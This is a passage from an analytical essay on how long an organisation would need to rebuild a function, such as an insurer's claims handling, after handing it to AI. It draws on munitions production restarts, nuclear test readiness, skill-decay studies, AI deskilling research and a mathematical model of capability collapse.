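One set of factories forges the steel bodies of the shells, and another fills them with explosive. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the planned and actual monthly output of the plants that make the bodies:

| Plant | Planned | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
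| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The inspector general called the metal bodies "the limiting factor", as quoted by Military Times. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but it can complete only 71,000 if that is how many bodies it has. The table also suggests a second limit, because the three working plants made about 10,000 more bodies a month than the Army turned into finished shells. The Army had also missed its target for filling shells, which may explain some of the gap.

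The Mesquite plant shows that a factory can be open and staffed without producing anything usable. In 2022 the contractor, General Dynamics, proposed buying a production line from Repkon, a Turkish company, rather than copying the forging method used at Scranton, because the line was already available. Repkon had designed the line for an older shell made of a different steel, and nobody had shown that it could make the newer one. The Army ordered three lines. Officials later called the project "high-risk, high-reward", according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026).

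Army leaders opened the plant with a ceremony in May 2024. Former workers told the news organisation ProPublica that the shells on display had come from elsewhere. They also described robot arms that caught fire and machines that cracked the steel. The company missed scheduled "first article" tests, which were meant to show that the plant could meet the Army's specifications for shells. By August 2025 it had missed eight deadlines, and the Army halted work on two of the three lines. By March 2026 the Army had spent $469 million on the plant, which had not yet made a shell body that met the specifications.

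General Dynamics says ProPublica mischaracterises events, and it told the inspector general that it had met or exceeded requirements. The company is now replacing most of the Turkish equipment with traditional machines like those at Scranton, and expects to start production in 2027. The method the Army chose for its speed has therefore delayed production by several years.

Even if every part of the Army's revised plan worked, the Army would reach its target of 100,000 bodies a month about three years late. The other three plants were due to reach 71,000 a month by September 2026. Mesquite is to add 20,000, and new suppliers the last 9,000 by December 2028. The inspector general doubts that the plan will work, because the Army has not explained how Mesquite would get from zero to the planned rate.

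The target had little to do with a calculation of need. El Español's *La guerra con Irán agrava el déficit de munición de EEUU* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in November 2026 that the Army had expanded shell production in response to shortages, without basing the increase on the Pentagon's total requirements. The Pentagon's working groups on raising munitions output had no authority to make decisions, according to Інше ТВ's *Пентагон за Ґегсета не здатний до комплексного планування* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether 36,000 shells a month is dangerously few or only fewer than planned.

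France started from lower output and has increased it more slowly. It made 30,000 shells of this size in 2022 and makes 60,000 a year now, with 150,000 planned for 2029. In October 2026 the only French company able to make the shell bodies went into receivership, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). The government is looking for a buyer. The new filling and machining lines it is paying for will be of little use without the bodies.

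The United States stopped making TNT, the main explosive in the shells, in 1986 and bought it abroad, which shows how an organisation can lose a capacity without noticing much. Slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, list approved TNT suppliers for the shell in Poland, Australia and India. ProPublica reports that the Army has now given a $435 million contract for a domestic TNT plant to a firm that began as Repkon's American offshoot. Even if the plant succeeds, the country will have gone about forty years without making TNT.

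In AI handover terms, buying TNT abroad resembles a supplier switch. TNT kept arriving, so losing the people and plants that had made it at home caused little trouble until demand rose everywhere at once.

### How far actual times exceeded the plans

The plans and results are easiest to compare side by side:

| Production | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Javelin | Double output within about two years | Up 14% from 2022 to 2024 |
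| 155 mm shells | 100,000 a month by October 2025 | 36,000 a month in March 2026 |
| Shell bodies at Mesquite | 30,000 a month | None to specification by March 2026 |
| PAC-3 MSE | 500 missiles a year | 550 a year, earlier than projected |

The Stinger shows that a restart can take four years, but it is weaker evidence that early estimates were too optimistic than people sometimes suggest. Loidolt contrasts an original estimate that production could resume in 2023 with deliveries in mid-2026 or later, but resuming production and delivering finished missiles are different milestones. According to Defense One, the Pentagon already gave 2026 as the delivery date when the Army placed the order in May 2022.

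The shell programme offers better evidence, because officials repeatedly forecast when they would reach the same target. At the Mesquite opening in May 2024, the Secretary of the Army said the goal of 100,000 "could slip a month or two", as Janes reported. That September, the Army's head of acquisition said any delays amounted to weeks, and "certainly not years", according to ProPublica. By July 2025 the date had moved to spring 2026, and the inspector general's report a year later gave no date.

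These people had reasons to sound confident. General Dynamics was selling a factory, and the Army had already committed to buying one. An insurer can expect similar confidence from the manager who bought its AI system, since a long reversal time would make the purchase look reckless. Estimates of restart time should therefore come from someone who doesn't benefit from a short estimate.

Optimistic schedules are common across American weapons buying. The GAO's 2026 review of 104 major programmes found persistent delays "signaling overly optimistic time frames", according to Air Force Times. *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reports that the shell's maker had delivered only 1.5% of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026. These figures concern new weapons, though, and developing something new is usually harder than restarting something old.

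The published cases also don't support a rule such as "double every estimate", because auditors and journalists write at length about plants that fail but give only a sentence to the Wilkes-Barre plant, which met its target. But an estimate deserves more trust when people have recently done every step in it. Among the failures, the Mesquite schedule depended on a process that nobody had tried for that product, and the Stinger schedule depended on replacing parts that no longer existed. The PAC-3 MSE line, which beat its schedule, was already running, and its managers had planned for parts going out of production.

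### Two attempts to fix a restart time in advance

The US government has at least twice given up a capability on the condition that it could be restored in time. The first time was at the end of the Cold War, when the government planned to cut its armed forces by about a quarter. Its policy of *reconstitution* was to form new military units and restart large-scale weapons production if a threat on the Soviet scale returned. Reconstitution was one of the four foundations of the 1992 National Military Strategy.

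Planners reasoned that a rival would need years to build such a force and that American intelligence would notice. The policy was safe as long as

*time to recognise the warning and agree to act + rebuilding time < warning time*

Warning time here means the time between the first signs of danger and its arrival. The condition resembles the inequality for handovers, but it compares rebuilding time with warning time instead of with how much disruption people can bear.

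The warning time was hard to count on because early signs of a threat are ambiguous, rearmament is expensive, and a government can always wait another year for better evidence. The rebuilding time was doubtful too. Loidolt recalls that, after a 1982 exercise, the Pentagon concluded that six months of accelerated production would bring only a negligible increase. The next administration's defence review, in 1993, gave reconstitution much less weight.

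A country can fail to act on a warning. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, eight years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That left ample time for a four-year restart, but the United States bought no Stingers for itself between the two events. The seizure was not the global threat that the planners of 1992 had in mind, and the Army had reasons to think its stocks were sufficient.

A sudden failure of an AI system gives no such notice, so the reconstitution rule suits only planned reversals. If a law banning automated claims decisions takes effect in two years, the insurer can plan to rebuild in that time, provided it starts early.

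The second attempt concerns explosive nuclear testing, which the United States stopped after September 1992. Its leaders wanted to be able to resume, so they set a readiness period, the longest acceptable time between a president's order and a test. In the 1990s this was two to three years. In 2003 Congress called for 18 months but did not provide enough money to maintain that level of readiness, and the official range returned to two to three years.

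By the late 2010s, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, estimated that a simple test explosion would take 6 to 10 months to prepare, with waivers from normal procedures. A fully instrumented test to investigate a problem with an existing weapon would take 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new capability would take about 60 months. A restart time is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the level of service to be restored.

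Unlike reconstitution, test readiness had a budget, a responsible agency and an official figure for how long resuming tests would take. Scientists also practiced many of the necessary skills, and used many of the instruments, in "subcritical" experiments under the Nevada desert, which use nuclear material but set off no self-sustaining chain reaction. But for more than thirty years nobody checked the official figure by carrying out a full test, and the people who had run the old tests retired. An insurer could avoid this weakness fairly easily by timing people as they decide a batch of real claims without the AI system.

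### What carries over to office work

An insurer can buy desks and computers within days, so equipment should account for much less of its rebuilding time than it does for a weapons manufacturer. The Stinger's four years are therefore not an estimate of how long it would take to rebuild claims handling. A firm with former staff nearby might restore simple claims work in a few weeks or months.

Obsolete inputs remain a problem, though they are harder to see. Handlers might once have looked up the price of a door in a printed catalogue. If garages now send estimates only in the AI system's format and the catalogue's publisher has closed, somebody has to collect the prices again before a new handler can decide anything. The original handlers' software may no longer run on the company's computers. Dependence on a single source could also matter. Loidolt cites a study of 35 munitions in which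 98% of the critical components from lower-level suppliers had only one source. An office might similarly depend on the last college that teaches a trade.

Training also has to pass on tacit knowledge, the skills that practitioners have never written down. Raytheon had the Stinger's blueprints but still needed the retirees. A claims manual may cover how to price a dented door but not how an experienced handler notices that the dent is older than the accident. In some professions, training people can also take longer than building machines. A radiologist needs more than ten years of education and training after leaving school, and emergency funding cannot reduce that to one year.

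Qualification may be the part that office managers most easily forget, because a bad decision looks much like a good one when it is issued. The insurer judges quality by how many appeals its customers win, but appeals take months, so the first results would arrive long after the new handlers had started work. To find out sooner, the insurer would need experienced handlers to re-examine a sample of the decisions. It also needs them to train the next group and decide the hardest claims, so every hour they spend checking delays full output. The length of the restart therefore depends heavily on how many experienced handlers are left and how well they can still do the work themselves.

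## Counting practitioners and measuring how fast skills fade

The second criterion is that too few practitioners remain. The insurer could look up its former claims handlers in its personnel files, but the job titles recorded there don't show whether those people can still do the work unaided.

### Why a headcount misleads

A headcount can miss the loss of a skill, because people can keep a job for years after losing the ability to do parts of it by hand. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems in Helsinki, on accountants who had used an automated accounting system with no AI for more than a decade. When they had to work without the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

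The content of a job can also change while its title stays the same. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 people answered both times. Of the participants, 82% reported spending less time writing code. Their effort had moved towards directing, checking and correcting the output of AI systems, which Vella and Blincoe call "supervisory engineering work". These are self-reports, and writing less code does not show that engineers have forgotten how. But a count of software engineers by job title no longer shows how many of them regularly write programs themselves.

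A headcount can also be too low, because a handler who retired last spring or moved to the complaints department might still be able to decide claims tomorrow. The best count would include everyone, inside or outside the company, who can pass a test on real claims with the AI system switched off. Without such a test, the insurer has to estimate people's remaining skill from how long ago they last decided claims.

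### Skill half-life

Suppose that a skill nobody practises shrinks by the same proportion every month. If λ is the decay rate, the share left after time *t* is e^(−λt), and the *skill half-life*, the time in which skill falls to half its starting level, is

*h = ln 2 / λ*

A skill's half-life is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by its decay rate, so a skill with a decay rate of 0.06 a month has a half-life of about 11.5 months.

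People also retire or change employers. If they leave at a rate *q*, the number remaining from an original group of N₀ is N₀e^(−qt). Multiplying the people who remain by the share of skill they retain gives the number of *effective practitioners*:

*effective practitioners = N₀e^(−(λ+q)t)*

Suppose the insurer moves its 200 handlers to other jobs on the day of the handover. Their skill has a half-life of one year, and half of them leave the company every five years.

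| Years since handover | Former handlers still employed | Skill left | Effective practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| 1 | 174 | 50% | 87 |
| 2 | 152 | 25% | 38 |
| 3 | 132 | 13% | 16 |
| 5 | 100 | 3% | 3 |

The minimum service of 800 urgent claims a week needs 40 handlers. The insurer has enough people for more than eleven years by headcount, but for 23 months counting only effective practitioners.

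The calculation counts four people with a quarter of their old skill as one practitioner. This is reasonable if fading skill only makes people slower, since four slow handlers can share the work of one fast one, but wrong if it makes them less accurate, because four people who misjudge claims can't replace one who judges them correctly. The insurer's limit of three successful appeals per hundred decisions implies a minimum level of skill. If that minimum is 70% of the handlers' starting skill, and they all started equal, they would all fall below it after about six months. The insurer would then still employ about 186 former handlers but have no practitioners. In reality people differ, so the number of practitioners would fall over some months rather than all at once.

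People usually relearn an old skill faster than newcomers learn it, which makes a short half-life less alarming. A handler who has been away for two years might need a two-week refresher instead of 18 weeks of training. Former handlers therefore shorten the rebuilding time even after they no longer count as practitioners.

### How fast trained skills fade in experiments

Psychologists have measured skill decay for about a century, usually by training people on a task, then testing them before and after a period without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 such results covering about 8,700 people. It expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Its best-known figure is a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, which means the average person would do worse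 than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

That figure rests on only three results. The losses also did not grow steadily with time. They averaged about 1.0 standard deviation after one to seven days and 1.5 in the second week, but only 0.65 between one and three months. One likely reason is that researchers tested different tasks at different intervals. People lost more on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and far more when researchers measured accuracy (1.0) rather than speed (0.3). Claims handling is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters, so it falls in the group with larger losses in both comparisons.

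A much larger successor, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve some movement. Without practice, people lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed, and 11 months by a mixture. The corresponding decay rates are about 0.11, 0.05 and 0.06 a month.

These are the best general estimates of a skill half-life, but they don't establish that decay follows the half-life formula. The analysis estimated a constant monthly loss in standard deviations. If people lost half their accuracy in 6.5 months and kept losing it at the same rate, they would have none left after 13 months, whereas a constant half-life would leave them a quarter. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which combined 111 results on workplace-relevant training, found a smaller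 average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and how long the skill went unused. The formula is therefore a convenient approximation for the first year or so, and the 3% in the last row of the insurer's table is little more than a guess.

Most of this evidence also comes from people who had only just learned the task, and 88% of the results that Arthur and his co-authors used came from laboratories. Their survey of earlier research describes *overlearning*, which means practising beyond the point of first getting it right, as the most important influence on skill retention. A handler with ten years' experience has overlearned the job, so the published half-lives are probably too short for her and more accurate for a colleague who finished training a month before the handover.

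### Forgetting in an aircraft factory

Organisations can lose skill even while they keep working. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard analysed the labour Lockheed needed to build each of its 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. Aircraft makers normally need less labour per plane as they gain experience, and so did Lockheed up to the 112th plane, which took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. After that, the hours rose again.

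Benkard explained the rise with a model in which each finished plane adds to the company's experience, but only 96% of the existing stock of experience survives each month. Accounting for this loss removed most of the error left by the standard learning model. He also tested whether a 1977 strike, the cost of speeding up production or input prices could explain the rise, but none explained it as well. Introducing a shorter version of the plane also contributed, because only about 70% of the experience gained on one version carried over to the other.

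If a company retains 96% of its experience each month, 61% remains after a year, and the half-life is about 17 months. Output falls by less than experience does. By Benkard's estimates, a company that lost 39% of its experience would need about 36% more labour for each plane, so it could still build planes, but more slowly.

Benkard's 17-month half-life includes both forgetting by individuals and losses from turnover, because he could not separate the two with his data. It therefore combines λ and *q* in the formula for effective practitioners, and an insurer that used it and then subtracted retirements would count losses from turnover twice. Turnover at Lockheed was also unusually disruptive, because a union agreement let senior workers move into vacancies and displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One job opening could set off as many as ten moves.

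### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The studies above concern disuse or turnover, not AI. The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

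The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might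 only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths.

The study's figures for examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and his co-authors take this as a hint that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But detection would also have fallen both with and without AI if the patients who came in early 2022 had fewer adenomas.

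*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The argument is weaker than it seems, because less attentive doctors would probably miss small, faint growths before large ones.

A Japanese study points the other way. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers suggest that the better doctors may have learned from the system. They also urge caution because this study was observational too, and the patients examined with and without AI may have differed in unmeasured ways.

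*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and two colleagues have since described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. Lenharo reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but this worry is not evidence of skill loss.

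Neither colonoscopy study is a sound basis for calculating a skill half-life. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so they never stopped practising. If their unaided work did get worse, the cause was something other than disuse, such as a habit of waiting for the machine to mark a growth, and it acted faster than the half-life formula would predict. The Japanese results make it plausible that regular unaided work protects a skill, but neither study tested a complete handover, after which there is no unaided work.

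van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the study under its own title, argue that doctors may be reallocating their skill. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for growths can attend to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI system is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with it and without it. The insurer would need the second of these to know how many practitioners it has.

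### Programmers who never learn the skill

AI can also reduce the number of practitioners by preventing beginners from becoming practitioners. In a trial that Lenharo describes, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, which people have to do when they check an AI system's work. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

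The trial measured how much people learned about an unfamiliar set of programming tools in one session, so it does not show that experienced programmers forget what they already know. Other experiments have the same limit. In a logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI assistant for help did worse once it was removed. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which would explain part of the difference.

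The supply of beginners may be shrinking as well. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, reports that enrolment at Epicodus, an American coding school, fell by more than 75% in the year to January 2024. The school did not publicly blame AI, and a weak job market could also explain the drop.

A count of practitioners should distinguish people who are losing a skill from those who never learned it. An employee who joined the insurer's claims department after the handover has no skill to lose and would have to learn the work from scratch. Applying the half-life formula to everyone in the department would credit these newcomers with skill they never had. The insurer should therefore record how long each person did the work unaided and when they last did so.

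### Rebuilding from a small number of practitioners

How much does it matter if only a few practitioners are left? Suppose each one can train *m* recruits in a training round, and the recruits can then teach in the next round. The number of practitioners, N, grows to N(1 + m) after one round and N(1 + m)² after two. The number of rounds needed to reach a target N* is

*rounds = ln(N\*/N) / ln(1 + m)*

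Each of the insurer's handlers can supervise four trainees, so the number of practitioners multiplies by five every 18 weeks. To reach the minimum workforce of 40, the insurer would need:

| Practitioners left | Rounds by the formula | Weeks, counting whole rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 18 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 36 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 54 |
| 0 | no answer | no answer |

Rebuilding time rises only with the logarithm of the shortfall. When *m* is 4, losing nine-tenths of the practitioners adds ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 rounds, whether their number falls from 200 to 20 or from 20 to 2. That is about 26 weeks for claims handlers but about seven years in a profession where a round takes five years, so a headcount means little without the length of the training.

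The formula optimistically assumes that people can teach a job as soon as they have learned it. The previous section's restart calculation for the insurer assumed that only the experienced handlers could teach, which makes growth linear. A single experienced handler adds four people per round and needs ten rounds, or about three and a half years, to bring the number to 40, while the formula gives just over a year. How serious a shortage of practitioners is therefore depends heavily on how soon recruits can teach.

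The insurer's last four handlers can decide 80 claims a week or train 16 people, but they probably can't do both at full speed. The formula also requires willing recruits, who may be scarce if everyone expects the AI system to return.

The formula breaks down at zero practitioners, because five times zero is zero. Chance becomes important when only a few remain. If each handler has a one in five chance of leaving or falling ill before training is complete, an insurer with one handler has a 20% risk of losing the skill, while an insurer with three has a risk of less than 1%. This assumes that their departures are unrelated, but three handlers who joined in the same year may well retire in the same year.

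### Where others draw the line

People who try to preserve crafts and languages must decide how few practitioners are too few, and they rely on numbers less than one might expect. Heritage Crafts, a British charity, publishes a Red List that sorts traditional crafts into four categories. A craft is "currently viable" if it has enough craftspeople to pass the skills to the next generation. It is "endangered" if it has enough but there are serious concerns about its future. It is "critically endangered" if it is at serious risk of dying out, for example because the number of makers is shrinking or there is no way to pass on the skills. It is "extinct" if nobody in the United Kingdom still practises it.

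Even a craft classed as extinct can be revived. Heritage Crafts listed sieve and riddle making as extinct in 2017, then moved it to critically endangered two years later because new makers had taken it up.

The language scales put even more weight on transmission. UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, calls a language "definitely endangered" once children no longer learn it at home as their mother tongue. It is "severely endangered" when grandparents speak it and parents may understand it but don't use it with their children. It is "critically endangered" when the youngest speakers are grandparents who use it only partially and infrequently. By this standard, a language with 100,000 speakers who are all over fifty is in more danger than one with 5,000 speakers whose children speak it.

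By the same reasoning, an insurer with 150 former handlers and no trainees would be more endangered than one with 15 handlers who train three newcomers a year. The training formula partly supports this. The first insurer could rebuild faster today, but it will lose this advantage as its handlers forget the work and retire.

These scales don't include a deadline by which a craft or language would have to recover. *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), a study by the American research organisation RAND, does include one. Countries design a new class of nuclear submarine only once in a decade or more, and designers gradually leave in between. RAND examined how many designers and engineers the United States should keep during such a gap so that it could design the next class on time and within budget. It recommended either starting the next design early and spreading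 the work over more years, or employing more designers than current work required.

A minimum core calculated this way depends on when the full workforce has to be ready. If the next design can start five years later, a smaller core is enough. The method therefore fits the definition of a point of no return better than a fixed number of practitioners does, although it requires an estimate of how quickly newcomers become useful.

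Britain, which RAND also studied, kept too small a core. It waited several years between designing its Vanguard submarines and starting on the Astute class, and lost much of its design expertise. The Astute programme ran years late, and Britain had to bring in engineers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. A country or company that has lost its own practitioners can sometimes borrow someone else's in this way, but an insurer won't be able to if every insurer hands its claims to AI.

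### Can people relearn a skill that nobody has?

Whether having zero practitioners is a point of no return depends on how much of the skill exists outside people's heads. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists of technology Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argues that nuclear weapons designers depend partly on tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice and from one another. For instance, computer models of an explosion leave gaps, and designers learn by experience how far to trust them. If all designers retired without training successors, later generations would have to do something closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it. This challenges the common assumption that the bomb can't be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks and the blueprints are in safes.

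Their historical evidence includes the Soviet Union, which had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but took about four years after the war to test its own, longer than the original wartime project had needed. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, even though British scientists had worked on the American one. The comparison is imperfect, because much of the time went into producing plutonium, which design skill could not have avoided. The Soviet case also shows that a country can acquire a difficult skill within years without a teacher present, a situation for which the training formula gives no answer.

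Records, retirees and AI tutors might all shorten that time. Written records can be enough to revive even a language. The Wampanoag people of Massachusetts had no fluent speakers of their language for more than a century, but they have been teaching it again since the 1990s, using a seventeenth-century Bible translation and old legal documents. But nobody alive can tell them whether their pronunciation is right. Retirees can correct such mistakes, as they did for the Stinger missile, but only while they are alive and still remember.

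An AI tutor is the most interesting of the three options, since a system that decides 4,000 claims a week has, in a sense, kept the skill in use. It could give recruits unlimited practice cases and comment on each answer, and the insurer would no longer be limited to four trainees per handler. Experiments with AI in teaching suggest that the results would depend heavily on the tutor's design. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, in which pupils with unrestricted AI help did better during practice but then worse on their own than pupils who had had no AI. A tutor with built-in limits on the help it gave largely avoided this harm. That is encouraging, but avoiding harm is a modest result, and the pupils were learning material that their human teachers already knew.

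Two further difficulties arise when no practitioner is left. First, if the insurer is taking claims back because it has found that its AI system judges them badly, the system would teach recruits the same mistakes. A tutor from another supplier might not share those mistakes, though it could if both companies trained their systems on similar data. Second, somebody has to judge whether the recruits have learned the job. For some functions the results are enough to go by, such as whether a program runs or crashes. For others, such as deciding whether a dent is older than the accident, it takes a practitioner to notice an error.

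The insurer could test an AI tutor while it still has experienced handlers. The tutor would train a group of recruits without the handlers' help. The recruits would then decide old claims with the AI switched off, and the handlers would mark their decisions.

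## A mathematical model in which lost skill does not return

The training formula doesn't work once an organisation has no practitioners, because nobody is left to teach the first recruits. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a similar difficulty across a whole population, where people with little skill learn slowly. They conclude that human skill collapses abruptly once AI systems pass a certain level of capability, and for practical purposes doesn't come back. If they are right, a single number could mark the point of no return for many functions.

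### The two equations

The model tracks two quantities that run from 0 to 1. *Capability*, H, is how well people can do the work without AI, and *delegation*, D, is the share of the work they hand to it. Capability changes at the rate

*dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD*

The first term represents learning. People learn only from the share of the work they still do, which is 1 − D. They learn slowly near full competence, because little is left to learn, and near zero, because new skill builds on old skill. The learning rate α sets the pace. The small number ε, usually 0.01, is people's remaining capacity to learn from scratch, for example through schools. The second term represents forgetting, with β as the decay rate, like λ in the half-life formula.

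If everyone delegates equally, delegation changes at the rate

*dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)*

Here K is the AI system's capability, on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the system is better than they are and less when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The last term is social pressure of strength δ, which makes people delegate more when others do.

Suppose the insurer's handlers are at 0.80 and its AI system is at 0.90. The handlers pass some claims to the system, get less practice and slip to 0.75. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15, so they delegate faster.

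### Two stable states and the saddle between them

When K is below 1, a population can settle in either of two stable states, meaning states it returns to after a small disturbance. In the autonomous state, people have full capability and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the dependent state, they have no capability and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1).

Between them is a *saddle*, a balance point like a mountain pass between two valleys. A ball placed exactly on the pass stays there, but a slight push sends it into one valley or the other. A ridge line through the pass separates the starting points that lead to autonomy from those that lead to dependence.

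With the rates that Park and his co-authors use in their simulations (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), the saddle lies at about H = 0.78 and D = 0.28 when K is 0.5, and at about H = 0.96 and D = 0.06 when K is 0.9. Better AI therefore leaves fewer starting points from which people remain independent. When K reaches 1, the saddle merges with the autonomous state, which stops being stable. The paper's title refers to a similar result in ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations.

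### Where the threshold comes from

To look for a threshold, Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people, with some random variation, at 50 levels of AI capability (K). The AI system was unavailable in 5% of time steps. When K was below 0.80, people's own capability was still above 0.80 after 200 steps. It ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, at 0.162 when K was 0.90 and at 0.045 when K was 0.95. Capability fell most steeply near K = 0.85, which the researchers call the critical threshold. This threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other rates.

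The threshold also depends on where people start. The simulated people began at about H = 0.8 and D = 0.1, so an AI system with K = 0.85 was better than they were from the first step. In a calculation from the paper's supplement, people who start at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 stay near full capability at every K below 1. Park and his co-authors attribute the lower threshold to random variation that pushes people over the ridge. But even without randomness, the printed equations take people from H = 0.8 and D = 0.1 to dependence when K is 0.85. An insurer with excellent handlers would therefore have a different threshold from one with mediocre handlers.

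The exact figures are hard to check. The simulations include a "scope" of 0.7, the share of tasks that AI can do, but the printed equations omit it. The supplement also describes a case with K at 0.90 and a 5% failure rate in which capability settles near 0.35, more than twice the 0.16 in the main text.

### How much practice would be enough?

The researchers also simulated a rule that people must do a fixed share of tasks without AI. With K at 0.9, the results were:

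| Compulsory practice | Final capability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The researchers recommend practising without AI 20% of the time, or one day a week, because this preserves 92% more capability than no practice. But people who start at about 0.8 still lose more than 60% of their capability and end well below 0.5, the researchers' threshold for resilience. Only the 40% rule keeps capability above that threshold.

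The first equation explains why a little practice achieves so little. If learning and forgetting balance, and ε is small enough to ignore, capability settles at

*H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D)*

With the simulation's rates, people who delegate half their work settle at a skill level of 0.4, and those who delegate more than 62.5% eventually lose nearly all their skill. In the simulations, people keep some skill with only 20% practice, probably because there is a cap on what AI can do. The useful quantity for the insurer is β/α, the speed of forgetting relative to learning. If its handlers forget slowly and relearn fast, one day of practice a week might be plenty.

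Breakdowns help for the same reason that compulsory practice does. When the simulated AI system was unavailable in 25% of steps, people ended at 0.346, compared with 0.127 when it never failed. An insurer could give its staff the same practice by switching its AI system off on days it chooses.

### How long recovery would take

Park and his co-authors write that a society that delegates for a decade would need "centuries of sustained AI-free practice" to recover. They reason that people with no capability begin to learn at the rate αε, so recovery takes roughly 1/(αε). With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, they estimate that reaching H = 0.5 takes about 2,000 time units.

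This treats the slow start as if it lasted throughout. As soon as people learn a little, H + ε grows and they learn faster. By the time H reaches 0.01, the pace has already almost doubled. With the AI system removed, D is zero and the first equation becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H). Integrating from H = 0 gives the recovery time:

*t = [ln((H + ε)/(1 − H)) − ln ε] / (α(1 + ε))*

For H = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 4.6/α, or 92 units, whereas 1/(αε) gives 2,000. Recovery time depends on ε only through its logarithm, so if ε were ten times smaller, recovery would take about 138 units rather than 20,000. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 77.8 units to 28.0, a factor of 2.8 rather than 25, which agrees with the logarithmic dependence.

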